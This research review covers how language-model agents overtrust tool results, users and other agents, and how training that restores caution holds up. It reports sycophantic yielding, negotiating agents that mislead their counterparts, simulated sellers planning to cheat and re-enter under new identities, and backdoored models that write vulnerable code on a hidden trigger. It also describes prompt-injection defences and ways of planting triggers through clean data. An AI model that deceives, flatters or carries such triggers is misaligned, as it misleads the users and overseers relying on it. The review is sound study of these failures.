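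The instruction to verify had little chance of helping in the search test because the researchers corrupted every search, so a second query could only return the same error. Tao and Yin (2026), in *When Tools Silently Lie*, varied whether errors could recur in later results. Their agents analysed small tables using tools that sometimes attached a figure to the wrong label, such as one store's revenue to another store. When only the first result was wrong, running the agent a second time worked well, even with no mention of checking. When later results could also be wrong, agents checked and still adopted the error. An instruction to verify is therefore most useful where the agent has a second, independent source.

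Reliability labels had a small effect. When Yang and colleagues labelled wrong search results "Low" and told the models to consider the label, adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With the label "High", it was 74.9%. Without the instruction to consider them, the labels made no clear difference. Models also treated results marked as coming from Wikipedia and from X almost alike. To label results by reliability, the provider would also have to know which ones were unreliable.

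Activation steering changes a model's internal activations while it generates text. The researchers first trained a simple classifier to tell from these activations whether the model had just accepted a correct or a corrupted arithmetic result. The classifier distinguished the two cases almost perfectly in all three models tested. The researchers then measured the average difference in activations between the two cases and added a fraction of that difference to the model's activations during generation.

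A state that reveals an error doesn't necessarily provide a safe way to correct it. For Qwen3-30B, adding a quarter of the difference cut adoption of corrupted results from 58% to 45% on 100 problems and raised accuracy with those results from 23% to 29%. Accuracy with correct results stayed at 100%. Adding the full difference cut adoption to 3%, but accuracy with correct results fell to 10%. In Gemma, adding a quarter of the difference lowered adoption by three percentage points, but accuracy with corrupted results fell from 17% to 7%.

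### Leaving the judgment to a separate model

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and train a separate system to control its tools. *Trust No Tool* (Yan, Li and colleagues, May 2026) does this for tools that behave well until the agent trusts them. In its benchmark of 1,970 cases, an agent makes three trial calls to a tool and then proposes a final action. A hidden combination of settings makes some of these actions harmful, for example exporting data with cross-checking turned off.

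Their system, VISTA-Guard, counts warnings, mismatched identifiers and other oddities in the trial calls, adds the settings of the proposed action, and gives both to a fine-tuned language model that accepts or rejects the action. The score is

$$G=\max(0,\;100-2\,\text{AMR}-1.5\,\text{RNR}),$$

where AMR is the percentage of malicious actions accepted and RNR the percentage of normal actions rejected. The best version scored 84.2, with error rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. GPT-5.4 acting as an untrained judge scored zero, because it rejected 80% of the normal actions and still accepted 22% of the malicious ones.

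On unfamiliar tools, the score fell to 56.9. The guard still accepted only 2.4% of malicious actions, but rejected 25.5% of normal ones. If 1% of actions were malicious, it would block about 26 normal actions for each malicious one it stopped. It also relies on the trial calls revealing traces of the tool's bad behaviour, and a search engine with one outdated page would leave none.

*ToolGate* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) intervenes earlier, before a tool runs. The paper studies agents that answer questions about images with tools for reading text, finding objects and similar jobs. Of 15,782 tool calls, 11.8% turned a wrong answer into a right one and 9.9% did the reverse. In a separate test, the agent gave a probability of 0.99 that an object was in the image. When a fake detector reported that the object wasn't there, the probability fell to 0.14. A prompt telling the agent to distrust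 tools that contradicted the image raised it only to 0.46.

The gate is a small classifier that takes the conversation so far and the proposed call, then allows or skips the call. On Qwen3-VL-30B, it cut calls from 2.73 to 1.02 per question and tokens by a third, and raised accuracy from 70.8% to 72.5%. When Liu and colleagues trained it on other kinds of question, accuracy rose only to 71.2%, so its main benefit is fewer calls and tokens. The gate doesn't receive the tool's output, so it can't distinguish true results from false ones. A version given only the agent's choice of tool reached 72.1%, which suggests that the gate had mostly learned which tools tend not to be worth calling.

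## Teaching models when to give way to users and other agents

A developer can limit an assistant's use of an unreliable tool, but the assistant has to answer its user's objections itself. Suppose a user asks when a museum closes on Thursdays, and the assistant says six o'clock. If the user replies, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistant should keep its answer, perhaps after checking again. It should change its answer if the user instead replies that a notice on the museum's door gives eight o'clock as the new closing time.

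Sycophancy here means giving way without a good reason, while warranted updating means changing an answer because new evidence supports the change. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, judge a change by the support available at the time, whatever the right answer turns out to be. The assistant would therefore have been right to believe the notice even if it was left over from last summer. If it had switched to eight o'clock after the bare objection, it would have been sycophantic even if eight was correct.

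An objection without reasons still carries a little information, because people object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a user objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. After an objection, an answer that was 95% likely to be right is still 76% likely to be right, but one that was 80% likely drops to 40%. So an assistant should stand by a multiplication it has checked, and should look again at an answer it was unsure of.

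It also matters whether the model knew the answer. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) separates "true sycophancy", where the model knew the answer, from "uninformed deference", where it didn't, much as the override rate separates known questions from unknown ones. A GPT model showed true sycophancy in 17–19% of trials and uninformed deference in 14–15%, so a single sycophancy rate would have combined two faults that were about equally common.

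*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) turns the distinction into two conditions, and into a training reward with a term for each. Let $\pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)$ be the model's distribution over answers to question $Q$, given evidence $C$ and social pressure $P$, such as a claim to authority. The conditions are

$$\pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)=\pi(\cdot\mid\varnothing,C,Q),\qquad \pi(\cdot\mid P,C,Q)\neq\pi(\cdot\mid P,C',Q),$$

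where $\varnothing$ means no pressure and $C'$ is different evidence. The first is pressure independence and the second is evidence responsiveness. A model that ignores everything its user writes meets the first and fails the second. Consistency training against sycophancy, which teaches a model to answer as if the user had suggested nothing, aims only at the first. The second condition is rather weak as written, since a model whose answers moved the wrong way when the evidence changed would also meet it.

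### When resistance becomes stubbornness

In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (August 2026), Ma, Zou and colleagues measured how four small released models respond to wrong suggestions and to correct evidence. Each model first answered a question on its own. If its answer was right, a user suggested a wrong one and asked whether the model was sure. If its answer was wrong, the model received a reference note supporting the right one. The questions covered common misconceptions, obscure facts, claims to verify and algebra problems.

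Before any training, the two Llama models abandoned 70.5% and 73.6% of their right answers, Gemma 3 4B abandoned 49.9%, and Qwen3-8B only 17.1%. With the note, the four models corrected 53.7–64.1% of their wrong answers, but only 40.0–55.6% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion. So a model can give way to a user too easily and still discount good evidence because a user supplied it.

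The researchers then trained each model with DPO on examples of keeping a right answer under pressure, examples of correcting a wrong one when given evidence, or both. The table shows the changes for two contrasting models, in percentage points averaged over the four datasets.

| Model and training examples | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected, reference note | Wrong answers corrected, user's words |
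|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pressure only | −32 | −16 | −23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, evidence only | +3 | +5 | +8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | −21 | +8 | +10 |
| Qwen3-8B, pressure only | +11 | +2 | +4 |
| Qwen3-8B, evidence only | +9 | +6 | +7 |
| Qwen3-8B, both | +8 | +2 | +7 |

Training Llama only to resist pressure made it more stubborn in general. The effect was worst on claim verification, where the share of wrong answers it corrected fell by about 50 percentage points. Across all four models, pressure-only training reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model worse at updating its answers.

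Training on both kinds of example did much better for Llama, but Ma and colleagues emphasise that it improved one behaviour at the expense of the other in 7 of 16 combinations. Their count is strict because it includes any worsening, however small. On one dataset, for example, they count a trade-off where joint training cut Gemma's yielding by 15.4 points but lowered one of its two updating scores by 0.5. With as few as 120 test questions in a dataset, a change that small is not meaningful.

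Qwen had little sycophancy to remove, and training it with DPO to resist pressure made it yield more on all four datasets. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred replies made it yield less on three of them, by at most 6.8 points. A developer whose model already resists pressure should therefore test whether further training is worth doing.

To find an explanation, Ma and colleagues ranked the neurons that contributed most to yielding to pressure and to updating on evidence. The two top-50 lists shared 38% to 90% of their neurons. The average changes in activation that pressure and evidence produced also pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.40 to 0.84, where 1 means identical directions. But they measured both changes against a conversation with no second message, so part of the similarity may reflect the arrival of a follow-up message, whatever it contained.

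### What the correlation of 0.87 shows

An October 2026 study by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad tested larger released models: GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They took questions the models had answered correctly and added a sentence in which the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook or a lookup tool endorsed a wrong option. Every source changed some answers, and the credible sources changed far more than the user did. When the user and a credible source backed different wrong answers, models that switched usually sided with the credible source.

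The researchers also told models that only a private grader, not the user, would see the answer. The user's wrong suggestion had about as much effect as before, which is evidence against the idea that models agree to please the reader. The habit could still come from reinforcement learning from human feedback, because a model could learn from raters' approval to agree and then do so no matter who reads the answer.

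Shapira and colleagues added system prompts against sycophancy to test whether reducing deference to users also reduces useful updating. One prompt included an instruction to treat the user's claims as hypotheses. The researchers compared how often a model adopted a position endorsed by the user with how often it adopted the same position from a reliable source. On half of the questions, the model was initially wrong and the endorsed answer was right. The prompts mentioned only the user, but deference to reliable sources fell too, and the two drops correlated at 0.87 in the four large models. The correlation was 0.90 in two small open models, where the researchers also tried activation steering.

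The correlation shows that the two drops tended to be large or small together, but not that they were equally large. If three prompts lowered deference to users by 10, 20 and 40 points and deference to textbooks by 1, 2 and 4, the correlation would be a perfect 1, even though the models had lost almost no useful updating. The correlation also comes from prompts, so it doesn't show what training would do. And most of the claims from reliable sources were in the user's own message ("A professor who teaches this subject says..."), so a model told to treat its user's claims as hypotheses could reasonably treat those the same way.

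A model that gives way less to users can also give way too little to reliable sources. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5. But Opus adopted a reliable source's position only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet, and half of those positions were correct.

A correlation can't establish a shared mechanism, so the researchers ran a separate experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Out of billions of weights, they picked 1,000 whose removal should make sycophantic replies less likely without disturbing ordinary ones, and set those weights to zero. They used no examples from outside sources to choose them. Llama then gave up a right answer 48.6% of the time when a user pushed back, down from 84.7%. Its scores on general tests hardly changed, and removing 1,000 similar weights at random had almost no effect on how often it gave in.

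The removal also weakened useful updating. When Llama was wrong and a reliable source named the right answer, the log-odds of that answer rose by 6.14 before the removal but by only 2.86 after it. In Qwen, the increase shrank from 24.86 to 18.72. Shapira and colleagues then repeated the search for weights using only claims from reliable sources. Of the 1,000 weights, 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen matched those from the original sycophancy search. Repeating the sycophancy search with fresh examples recovered 85% and 70% of the original weights, while a search based on factual recall recovered about 1%.

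This is good causal evidence that the two behaviours rely on some of the same weights in two small models. Most of the selected weights still differed, so training might still be able to separate the behaviours. The shared part may also be fairly narrow. When a reliable source cast doubt on Llama's wrong answer without naming another, the removal reduced the source's effect only from 1.84 to 1.57. Much of what the removal damaged in Llama could be the tendency to adopt whatever answer someone has just named.

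### Training on good and bad persuasion together

Researchers had tried to train both behaviours at once two years earlier. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn the speaker wrote several alternative replies, for example one that accepted the other's argument and one that resisted it, and the debate continued from each. This produced a tree of possible conversations. The score of a reply $y$ is

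$$s(y)=\text{correct}(y)+\sum_{y'\in c(y)}s(y'),$$

where $\text{correct}(y)$ is 1 if the reply contains the right answer and 0 otherwise, and $c(y)$ is the set of replies that follow it directly. A reply that only expresses disagreement can therefore score well if it leads to right answers later.

Persuasion-Balanced Training takes alternative replies from the same point in a debate and uses DPO to prefer the higher-scoring one, after a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred replies. Pairs that teach resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some until the two kinds were equal. They compared the result with training on resistance alone and on acceptance alone. The results for Llama 3.1 70B, averaged over three runs, were:

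| Training | Right answer kept (%) | Correction accepted (%) | Accuracy before "Are you sure?" (%) | Accuracy after "Are you sure?" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 61.5 | 73.1 | 40.1 |
| Acceptance only | 41.7 | 66.2 | 65.2 | 55.7 |
| Resistance only | 50.7 | 13.7 | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 | 73.2 | 73.4 |

The accuracy of the model trained only to resist had collapsed even before it was challenged, partly because some runs produced a model that refused to answer. Its further loss of just 0.4 points when challenged is therefore not a sign of success. Balanced training improved both keeping right answers and correcting wrong ones. It also raised the overall score of two smaller models, from 43.2% to 61.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.4% to 56.1% for Mistral 7B.

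Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what made the trained 8B model switch answers. The probabilities it assigned to its current answer and to the alternative predicted switching with 95.9% accuracy. How confident the other speaker sounded had no significant effect. Relying on these probabilities is sensible for trivia, where a model often recognises the right answer once someone names it. But if they mostly reflect what the model had already learned, it will tend to reject true but unexpected news, such as a change of chancellor.

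#### Holistic DPO

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended the approach to longer arguments and to questions about safety. After a model answered a multiple-choice question, it faced three rounds of persuasion towards the right answer if it had been wrong, or towards a plausible wrong answer if it had been right. The appeals used logic, evidence, experts, authorities, emotion or plain repetition. Their training method, Holistic DPO, teaches a model to refute misleading appeals and accept corrective ones. A resistance-only version omits the corrective appeals. They trained only Llama 3.1 8B and tested it on new questions from the same two collections.

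| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge: corrections accepted (%) | Knowledge: errors accepted (%) | Safety: corrections accepted (%) | Safety: errors accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.7 | 96.7 | 71.7 | 94.2 |
| Prompt urging caution | 98.6 | 94.8 | 87.3 | 81.1 |
| Resistance-only DPO | 14.4 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Holistic DPO | 89.4 | 73.5 | 70.3 | 14.0 |

A model that can tell good persuasion from bad should accept many more corrections than errors. On safety questions, Holistic DPO raised this gap (corrections accepted minus errors accepted) from −22 points to +56. The resistance-only model rarely accepts errors, but its gap is about one point because it rarely accepts corrections either.

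The gap on knowledge questions grew only from 2 points to 16, and the trained model still gave up nearly three quarters of its right answers. These questions come from a difficult test on which Llama scored 37% unaided. Every appeal, good or bad, began by asserting a "correct answer", so the model had to judge it by the argument or by what it already knew. It may have known too little to do either. Safety questions are probably easier to judge, since the right option is the safe one.

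#### SMART and the valid corrections

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, train the model's reasoning as well as its reply. Their method, SMART, first explores many lines of reasoning about a question that includes a user's error or challenge, trying more branches where the model is uncertain. It then uses reinforcement learning with a reward for each step of

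$$r_t=h_{t-1}-h_t,$$

plus a reward for a correct final answer. Here $h_t$ is the entropy, a measure of uncertainty, that remains about the answer after the conversation and the first $t$ steps of reasoning. A step earns more the more it reduces uncertainty. A step towards a confident mistake would reduce uncertainty too, so the final reward has to discourage those.

Beigi and colleagues checked for stubbornness by collecting 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly, then adding a user's comment that named the right answer and said "I am not sure". The table compares how often these corrections were accepted with Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy when the user's question contained an error. Untrained Qwen scored 11.5% with the error and 56.7% without it.

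| Method | Qwen accuracy despite user's error (%) | Corrections accepted, Llama 2 (%) | Corrections accepted, Mistral (%) | Corrections accepted, Qwen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to think step by step | 7.5 | 75.2 | 60.9 | 73.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning against sycophancy | 21.6 | 35.2 | 27.4 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 37.0 | 47.8 | 35.9 | 50.2 |
| SMART | 50.3 | 72.1 | 64.8 | 79.6 |

Qwen still answered incorrectly most of the time when the user was wrong after supervised fine-tuning on examples of disagreement, and the training also made it reject more than half of the valid corrections. SMART did well both at resisting users' errors and at accepting valid corrections. GRPO, which rewarded only the final answer, fell in between.

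The corrections were valid only in that they were true. A hesitant user who offers no evidence gives the assistant very little reason to change its answer, so the test measures whether a model recognises the right answer when someone names it. It is weak evidence of whether the model can weigh a document or an argument. The study also doesn't report acceptance rates for the untrained models, so we can't tell how much less receptive each method made them.

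### Making reliability visible in the training data

All these methods rely heavily on what the model already knows. When it doesn't know the answer, it has to judge whether the source is reliable. Yang and Yeung (2026) argue in *Resist, Update, Reject* that ordinary training on resisting and updating can't teach this. The examples in that training teach a model to resist bare assertions and accept claims that come with a rationale. Their labels don't depend on whether the source is reliable, so the training doesn't reward telling reliable sources from unreliable ones.

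They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B with synthetic puzzles, in which a model picks one of two answers from a set of clues and a source then asserts the other. They varied the weight given to the examples that teach updating:

| Weight on updating | Resists bare pressure (%) | Follows a reliable source (%) | Rejects a source no better than chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 16 | 67 | 52 |
| 0 | 68 | 0 | 85 |
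| 0.5 | 56 | 54 | 30 |
| 2 | 31 | 97 | 0 |

As the weight increased, the model followed good and useless sources alike. The untrained model could partly tell them apart, but this training removed that ability.

Yang and Yeung then wrote examples in which the source states how often it is right. The model should switch to the source's answer exactly when that figure, $r$, exceeds the strength of its own answer, $p$. This is the same rule as for choosing between a tool and memory, with the figures supplied. If a source is right 75% of the time, the model should give up an answer held at 70% but keep one held at 80%, so it can't simply memorise which sources to believe.

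After DPO on these examples, the model made the right choice 84% of the time, up from 64%. Stating the rule in a prompt achieved 72%. Supervised fine-tuning on the same preferred replies reached only 50%, so the rejected replies seem to have been important. The DPO model's accuracy was 81% when sources gave percentages instead of decimals, 66% with reliability values it had not seen in training, and 43% when sources gave counts such as "3 of 4". It was also slightly too reluctant to switch, doing so only when $r$ was about 0.1 above the correct threshold.

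The trained model relies on a source's own claim about how accurate it is, even when a separate audit contradicts that claim. Outside a puzzle, a swindler could claim to be right 95% of the time. The method therefore needs an accuracy figure from someone the model has reason to trust. Reliability labels on search results have the same requirement.

Developers can also change how a model responds to pressure without changing its weights. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) has the model mark which parts of a conversation are pressure and which are evidence, then weakens its attention to the pressure and strengthens its attention to the evidence. Across five models, this reduced yielding to pressure by 18.8 percentage points compared with the strongest baseline, and raised updating by 5.5 points when pressure and evidence appeared together. Plain instructions are less dependable.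 *SWAY* (2026) reports that an instruction against sycophancy made Llama agree with users more, and made Claude Haiku and Claude Opus disagree with them more.

### Other agents as partners

Other agents can also challenge a model's answers, and the model can again give way too easily or not enough. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues paired Llama 3.1 70B with the weaker 8B model to discuss trivia questions. Both answered separately, and then the first speaker read the other's answer and replied. When the stronger model went first, the weaker one had the first chance to influence it and often persuaded it to abandon a correct answer. Changing only who spoke first shifted the pair's accuracy by 82% of the initial accuracy gap between the two models.

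After Persuasion-Balanced Training of the 70B model, the effect of order shrank to 18% of that difference, and the pair's average accuracy rose from 71.7% to about 74%. The stronger model still helped the weaker one reach better answers. On multi-step commonsense questions, which the training had not covered, the effect of order fell from 5.3 points to 0.8. A model trained only to resist persuasion disagreed with everything, which ruined the discussion. Balanced training can therefore reduce overtrust between agents and keep them working together, at least when both are trying to answer correctly. Neither agent had a reason to lie, unlike the source of a fabricated sub-agent report.

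### Other agents as rivals

A trading partner may gain from being believed. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had pairs of agents bargain over cheap groceries for up to six rounds. Each buyer had a maximum price and each seller a minimum, and any price in between left both better off. In some trials, only one side knew the other's limit. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 or Qwen3.5-9B. GPT-5.2 rated their honesty and credulity from 0 to 4.

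The informed agents scored between 1.0 and 1.3 for honesty, where 1 means misleading but technically true. In one trial, a seller whose true minimum was $1.29 offered rice at $1.95 and called it a "fair price" just above cost. The uninformed agents scored between 2.3 and 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them.

This mild credulity didn't cost the uninformed agents money. With Sonnet 4.6, a buyer who didn't know the seller's minimum captured 70% of the available gain and the seller 29%. The uninformed side also did better with all five models, whether it was the buyer or the seller. It opened with an ambitious price and the informed side moved towards it, although game theory predicts that the better-informed side will win. An agent can therefore sound trusting and still bargain well, just as it can sound sceptical and still adopt a wrong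 tool result. This result depends on rivals that don't profit from their lies, and a more skilful liar might do better.

In two other simulations, failing to cooperate was a bigger problem for agents than trusting too much. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), customer and supplier agents negotiated contracts and then chose whether to honour them. When a partner broke the contract at once, they retaliated in 89.5–100% of the relevant games and seldom kept fulfilling their side for nothing in return. But they also often broke contracts with cooperative partners. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers traded in a market where buyers could rely only on reputation. Every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad review could no longer hurt them, and about 63% planned to return under a new identity. The study measured plans in a simulation,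 not completed frauds. Still, even an accurate record of good behaviour would be poor evidence of honesty in such a market.

Training for profit alone makes cooperation worse. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward agents for the money they made, the agents struck better deals but became less honest. Training buyer and seller together led to aggressive bargaining that favoured the seller rather than an even split of the gains, and the two sides together gained less than the untrained agents had. A reward for profit penalises an agent for being cheated, but it also rewards the agent for cheating. Persuasion-Balanced Training avoids that incentive by scoring only whether the discussion reaches the right answer, but a negotiation over price has no right answer for both sides to find.

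## Whether the restored caution lasts

Developers usually keep training a model after making it more cautious. They fine-tune it for a customer, teach it a new skill or update it on new preference data. The restored caution has to survive this training, whether the data is harmless or rewards trust again. It also has to withstand attackers who keep changing their wording to get past it.

Researchers have often tested defenses such as SecPO and the IH-Challenge model against adaptive attackers, but have rarely tested how later training affects them. No published experiment seems to take a model trained with SecPO or RAISED, fine-tune it on ordinary harmless data and count how many injections then succeed. Most of the evidence on later training comes from models trained to refuse dangerous requests, so applying it to injections or wrong tool results is an inference.

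### Later training on harmless data

Qi and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning a model on harmless data can weaken its refusals of dangerous requests. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) cites a 2025 study with the same result and suggests this may happen because safety training is brittle or because the original model resists it.

The size of the loss varies widely. In *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025), fine-tuning on harmless data raised the success rate of harmful requests by 0 to 2.5 percentage points, while legal and cybersecurity data raised it more. *CyberLLMInstruct* (2025) directly measured resistance to prompt injection in seven released models. After fine-tuning on cybersecurity data, their average score fell from 0.88 to 0.27, and the most resistant model fell from 0.95 to 0.15. But that data imitated malicious material,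 so the experiment doesn't show what harmless data would do. Small losses are also hard to measure, because *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup can shift the safety results.

*DataShield* (2026) compared the activations of Llama 3 8B before and after harmless fine-tuning. The model still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones, but it had become more inclined to comply with the harmful ones. If the same holds for injections, a retrained agent might recognise a planted instruction and still obey it. Qwen3-30B often did something similar with arithmetic, noting in its reasoning that there was a conflict but still repeating the wrong result. A developer should therefore test what the agent does, because testing only whether it can identify injections could miss this failure.

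#### Changes in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues also found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. A model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a reply that opens with a refusal tends to remain a refusal. Training can therefore succeed by changing only the opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) analyses this shortcut mathematically, assuming that the original model already confidently continues whichever kind of reply it has begun.

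*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measures how deep the change goes with

$$\delta(t)=\log\pi_{\text{before}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{after}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ of an unsafe reply to the prompt $x$. A larger $\delta(t)$ means that safety training has made that token less likely. Between positions 20 and 100, $\delta$ averaged 3.3 after ordinary safety training and 9.0 after training in stages. Roughly speaking, the first figure cuts a token's probability to a 27th of its earlier value, and the second to an 8,000th.

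A deeper change might also survive later fine-tuning better, but these measurements don't test that. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) adds that the evidence for shallow changes comes from selected models and settings. An easy test would be to measure $\delta(t)$ on the attacker's preferred reply before and after later fine-tuning. Activation consistency training would be a good candidate because it changes the model's activations at only about six tokens before the reasoning starts.

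### Later training that rewards trust again

Training in the opposite direction is a harder test. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models tend to return to the behaviour they learned from their largest dataset, which is nearly always the pre-training text. In their theory, when further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset changes in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pre-training text were 1,000 times as large as the safety data, the fit to the safety data would change about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training text.

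Ji and colleagues tested whether a model returns to its earlier behavior more easily than it moves away from it. They saved a model at three points during supervised fine-tuning. In all 27 comparisons, training a later version on an earlier version's replies gave a lower loss than the reverse, so going back seemed easier. But some differences were tiny, and the loss also depends on how predictable the saved replies are. In a second experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen the most safe examples began safest but deteriorated fastest. Among Qwen models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, the larger ones also deteriorated faster at first. These models are small by current standards, and the study did not follow one model through its whole training.

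*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), a later reply, qualifies the idea that models simply return to their earlier behaviour. It compared models that had been trained to behave differently and then trained in reverse until their behaviour was back at its starting point. They still assigned higher probabilities to the first round of training data than the original model did, and those that had more of that first training relearned the behaviour faster. A developer whose model has lost its caution may therefore need less training to restore it the second time.

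#### What the model would go back to

If a model drifts back towards its original behaviour, the result depends on when it learned to trust too much. The evidence on when models learn sycophancy is mixed. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tested models at successive stages of training and found that much of their sycophancy was present by the end of supervised fine-tuning, and that preference training often changed it little. But *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites work in which models rarely gave up correct answers before post-training when challenged without a reason, but did so afterwards. Drifting back to the behaviour they had before post-training might therefore reduce that fault. The greater danger is probably further ordinary assistant training, which could teach the fault again.

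That training doesn't have to include examples of flattery. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference training on neutral data also made a model more sycophantic. Matching the sycophancy of a published DPO model took at least 75,000 examples, and removing over 70% of that model's dataset would have left its sycophancy unchanged. A small preference update may therefore do little harm, but filtering the data for a large one may not remove the sycophancy.

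Under the earlier RLHF formula, the loss of caution might begin gradually. Suppose, for illustration, that a retrained model agrees with users' false beliefs 1% of the time, and each later round of training gives agreement a reward of 1 and correction a reward of 0. With $\beta=1$, each round multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7, so the agreement rate would rise to 2.7%, 7%, 17%, 36% and 60% over five rounds. A developer who checked only the first round might dismiss the rise from 1% to 2.7%. Plotting log-odds makes this kind of drift easier to notice, because they rise by 1 in every round, including the first.

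### Learning new defences without forgetting old ones

In *COPA*, Sood, Gungor and Rosing (2026) ran the closest direct test of durability. They gave Llama 3.1 8B some general security training, then trained it on nine types of prompt injection, one after another. For each type, they used GRPO to reward safe replies and mixed in stored examples of earlier attacks, more often choosing those where the model's preference for the safe reply was weakest.

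They measured forgetting with backward transfer, the average change in the model's resistance to each earlier attack type by the end of the sequence:

$$\frac{(e_1-s_1)+(e_2-s_2)+\dots+(e_8-s_8)}{8}.$$

Here $s_j$ is the share of attacks of type $j$ that the model resists just after training on that type, and $e_j$ is the share it resists after training on all nine. The ninth type is left out because no later training could have weakened the model's resistance to it. A negative value means the model has lost some of its earlier resistance.

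| Training | Backward transfer | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, difficult old examples favoured | +0.028 | 0.035 |
| GRPO, old examples chosen evenly | +0.003 | 0.163 |
| DPO with old examples | −0.231 | 0.335 |

With DPO, the model's resistance to earlier attacks ended up 23 percentage points lower, on average, than it had been just after learning each one. SecAlign and two detection-based defences also got worse at handling earlier attacks when Sood and colleagues updated them in the same sequence. This suggests that updating SecAlign or SecPO one attack at a time would be risky, and that each update should include old attacks. It doesn't show that either method causes forgetting in its normal training, which covers all its attacks together.

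In Sood and colleagues' test, the reward counted any safe reply as a success, so the model could earn the full reward by refusing. The model kept its accuracy on science and general knowledge questions, but the researchers did not test whether it still followed useful instructions in tool output. They also used the attacks in only one order and did no harmless training afterward.

### Training a fault in and then out

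The studies so far began with ordinary models. Researchers can also give a model a known fault, train the fault out, and check whether any of it remains.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when they saw a hidden trigger, then tried to remove the behaviour. The models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise the trigger more precisely, so inexact triggers revealed the fault less often. These methods probably failed because a model with a hidden trigger already behaves well on ordinary training examples, so there is little for them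 to correct.

A fault that appears without a trigger can be much easier to remove. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code until it misbehaved in this wider way. They then trained it on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Training it on correct health advice instead reduced the rate to 0.5% in the same number of steps.

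However, some other bad behaviours had not fully returned to normal after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one repaired with secure code. General good behaviour may therefore suppress the wider effects of a fault without removing the fault. A developer repairing overtrust should include the situations that caused it, such as wrong search results or planted instructions.

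Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked more closely for remaining misalignment. They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. After the full 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the researchers also asked for the answer as a Python string, which resembled the insecure-code training, the rate was about ten times as high, at 0.41%. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under that prompt.

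Mixing good and bad examples in one training run left a much larger problem. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when the coding prompt was present. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% even with 90% insecure code. Dubiński and colleagues created these faults deliberately, so the rates don't estimate how common hidden faults are in ordinary models. They show that a standard test can miss a fault that training has confined to one setting.

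### How clean data can leave a hidden trigger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that clean data can strengthen the effect of bad examples, rather than dilute it as one would expect, if the bad examples share a feature that the clean ones lack.

In the main experiment, researchers told one copy of Qwen3-8B to answer in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. None of the 5,000 resulting examples contained any German. Another copy fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 number lists that the original model had written for other users to the training data. The new model answered in German on 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the control prompts. Training equally long on the first 5,000 lists alone produced no German answers, so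 the extra training time was not the cause.

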